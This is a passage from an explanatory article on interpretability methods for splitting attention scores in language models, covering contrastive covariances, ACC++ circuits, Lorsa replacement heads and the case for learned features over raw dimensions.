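Training millions of features is expensive, and HeadVis relies on a set of 10 million. Two methods from February 2026 split attention scores without them. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a property that the researcher chooses, such as whether a word belongs to the category that a question asks about. They collect queries together with keys that match them in this property and keys that don't. Then they average the products of query and key coordinates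 in each group and subtract:

ΔC = average of q kᵀ for matching keys − average of q kᵀ for the others

A made-up example shows what the subtraction does. Each query is (z, 1), where z is 1 for animals and −1 for fruit, equally often. Matching keys are (z, 2) and the others are (−z, 2). The product of the first coordinates averages 1 for matching keys and −1 for the others, while the product of the second coordinates is 2 for both. The difference is 2 in the first coordinate and 0 in the second, so only the coordinate that encodes the category remains. In a real head, the relevant directions rarely line up with single coordinates, so Lee and colleagues find them with a singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into pairs of directions ordered by strength. They count the strong pairs to determine how many directions the property takes up.

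In Llama 3.1 8B, some heads pick out the items of a given category from a list. In the heads studied, each of five categories took up just one direction. Exchanging two tokens' key components along all five directions, so that a fruit had an animal's components, for example, moved much more attention between the tokens than doing the same along five random directions. It didn't move all of the attention, so the heads must also use something else.

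Another experiment used prompts in which nine objects are in nine boxes and the model has to identify the box that contains the jam. An attention head can find the box by the jam's position in the list or by the word "jam" itself. Position took up two or three directions, and the word took up nine or ten. Exchanging either set of components moved part of the attention, and exchanging both moved most of it.

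As with learned features, the score then splits into a part for place, a part for the word and a remainder. In the example Lee and colleagues give, some of the score at each token remains unexplained. The split also shows that the place component favoured one wrong box and the word component another, which the final weights would hide. The sizes of the parts depend somewhat on which property the method removes first, because it assigns any overlap between the two sets of directions to that property.

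The main limitation of contrastive covariances is that they can only confirm or measure a property the researcher has already thought of, whereas a learned feature can reveal one that nobody suspected, such as a Zambian connection. In small trained models where Lee and colleagues knew the true answer, the method also failed to recover the right number of directions when the head had too few dimensions for both properties. They don't know how often that happens in large models.

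### Following the directions in the weights

ACC++ needs neither trained features nor a property chosen in advance. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, apply the singular value decomposition to the matrix that combines a head's queries and keys. This gives pairs of directions, u_k for the query side and v_k for the key side, each with a strength σ_k, and the score becomes

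Σ σ_k (h_i · u_k)(v_k · h_t)

Each hidden state is also the sum of the outputs of earlier heads and feed-forward networks. ACC++ treats every combination of an earlier component and a direction as a candidate signal. It removes signals in order of their estimated effect on the attention weight, stopping when the weight falls below a threshold. It recomputes the softmax over all tokens after each removal, so a signal counts if it raises this token's score relative to the others. Query-key attributions leave out this competition between tokens. Repeating the process for each earlier head produces a circuit, a graph of the components and signals behind the attention on one prompt.

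Franco and colleagues tested the method on prompts like the earlier one about Alice, Bob and the drink. The table compares the average number of components per circuit with the number found by the previous version, which approximated softmax. The last column gives the share of signals with a description that passed a statistical test.

| Model | Components, previous version | Components, ACC++ | Interpretable signals |
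|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 50% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 688 | 87 | 31% |

A language model wrote the descriptions, and a signal passed if a judge, also a language model, accepted its description more often for texts where the signal was strong than for random texts. This is a low bar, and Franco and colleagues acknowledge that it separates signal from noise but doesn't measure the quality of a description. The share of signals that passed is also lowest in the largest model, which has only about 2 billion parameters.

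In GPT-2, a head in the tenth layer attends from the last word to the name that should come next, whether that name came first or second in the opening of the sentence. A heat map would not show that the head relies on different signals in the two cases. When the name comes second, as "Kelly" does in "Jack and Kelly", four earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair, and the tenth-layer head matches that mark. When the name comes first, the head relies on more general cues about parallel structure. The signals it receives in the two cases point in partly opposite directions.

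Removing some of the signals often changed how well the model did the task, although it barely altered the hidden states. But the circuits don't trace what caused a feed-forward network to write a signal, and the threshold for stopping comes from a rule of thumb.

### Thousands of smaller heads

If one head can do three unrelated things, replacing the heads may be better than analysing their scores. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Lorsa, a trained substitute for an attention layer. Lorsa receives the same hidden states as the original layer and learns to reproduce that layer's output with far more heads, each of which can write in only one direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 32,000 Lorsa heads replace the 32 heads of each layer, and 128 of them are active at any token.

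Since a Lorsa head writes in one direction, its value for each token is a single number v_t, and its activation is α_1 v_1 + … + α_n v_n. The product α_t v_t is token t's exact contribution, including its sign, so measuring it doesn't require vector lengths or cosines.

The small heads can be very specific. For the prompt "36+62=", He and colleagues found three that fetch the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Automated tests measured how well descriptions from people or models could account for a unit's activity. The heads did about as well as features from sparse autoencoders, with 6 wins, 3 losses and 15 ties.

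He and colleagues also estimate that about a quarter of their units are spread over several of the original heads, so no single head's map would show them. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, reports similar evidence. When they restricted each unit of a comparable replacement to one original head, it needed two to four times as many active units to reach the same accuracy. However, Luger and colleagues say they know of no confirmed example of this in a real language model.

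The disagreement is partly about what counts as a behaviour spread across heads. Luger and colleagues count only behaviour that makes no sense in any single head and appears only when several are taken together. One of He and colleagues' units, which copies the word "you", draws almost equally on two heads in the original model, but it doesn't qualify because both heads also copy words on their own.

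Lorsa splits the outputs of heads more thoroughly than their scores. Groups of 64 or 128 small heads share the same query and key matrices, so all the heads in a group have the same attention map and differ only in what they read and write. In He et al.'s tests, giving the heads smaller queries and keys made Lorsa perform much worse. Jermyn et al. had similar trouble when they tried to rebuild attention patterns from features that each compare tokens along one direction. These results and the "Aunt Mary Sue" case suggest that where a head attends often depends on several directions at once.

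Luger and colleagues also object that restricting each head to one output direction breaks up behaviours that may belong together. Copying an earlier word is arguably one behaviour, but Lorsa has separate heads for copying "you", last names, abbreviations and Italian words. Lorsa is also a new network that learns its own queries and keys, so explaining why it attended to a token doesn't necessarily explain the original. Most of its heads are never active. The approach has nevertheless become easier to use. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets anyone trace prompts through Qwen3-1.7B, with Lorsa replacing attention and sparse substitutes called transcoders replacing the feed-forward networks.

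### Why features and not dimensions

A score also splits into parts without any of these methods. It is a dot product, so it is already a sum with one term per dimension. The trouble is that these terms are arbitrary. Take a query (1, 1) and a key (2, 1), and ignore the divisor. The first dimension contributes 2 and the second 1, for a score of 3. Now turn both vectors by 45 degrees, to (1.41, 0) and (2.12, −0.71). The score is still 3, but all of it comes from the first dimension. Multiplying W_Q and W_K by the same rotation would do this to every query and key and leave every score in every text unchanged, so nothing in the model's behaviour favours one split over the other. (Position-dependent rotations restrict this freedom without removing it.)

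Splitting scores into pairs of learned features avoids this problem, because the features belong to the hidden states and f_mᵀ M f_n stays the same when queries and keys rotate together. The singular directions in ACC++ avoid it too. The split in Choi and colleagues' per-dimension attention isn't arbitrary either, because each coordinate has its own softmax.

As Liu and Deng explain, a language model also represents more features than it has dimensions, which forces the features to overlap. Three features can share a plane if they point 120 degrees apart, for example along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first coordinate then changes whenever any of the three is active, and a value of −0.5 could mean the second feature or the third. A sparse autoencoder can give each of the three its own entry, but singular directions can't, because they have to be at right angles and a head has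 no more of them than its keys have dimensions.

But raw units aren't always worse than learned features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many of the features transcoders learn are really just neurons, the single units inside a feed-forward network. The paper kept only the most active neurons in each layer, in some versions with small learned corrections, and compared the result with transcoders. The transcoders' error in reproducing the layer's output fell between those of two corrected versions, but they changed the model's predictions considerably more than any of the neuron versions did. This doesn't mean that the individual dimensions of queries and keys are good units too, because they lack the non-linear function that each neuron applies separately. That function is why rotating a layer's neurons would change what the model does.

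The best evidence that learned features matter to attention in general comes from Liu and Deng. They used only the weights of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B to predict which features would strongly direct a head's attention when active on the query side and which would attract it when active on the key side. They then removed each feature from a text in which it was active and measured the change in attention. Across their tests, the median effect of removing query-side features was 43 to 2,161 times that of removing comparable features without this role. For key-side features, it was 9 to 37 times.

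They also found that the features with the most influence on attention are often not the easiest to label. In most layers of Gemma 2, features that correspond to a coherent group of words contributed less to attention than other features did. In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, features that respond to particular input words could contribute more. A list of the largest pairs may therefore contain many that nobody can label, and the published examples, with labels such as "Aunt" or "correct answer", are probably clearer than most.

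Luger and colleagues propose a test of whether researchers have found the right units. They would like someone to take the head with three behaviours, build three separate heads that each perform one, and show that together they reproduce the original head's output.
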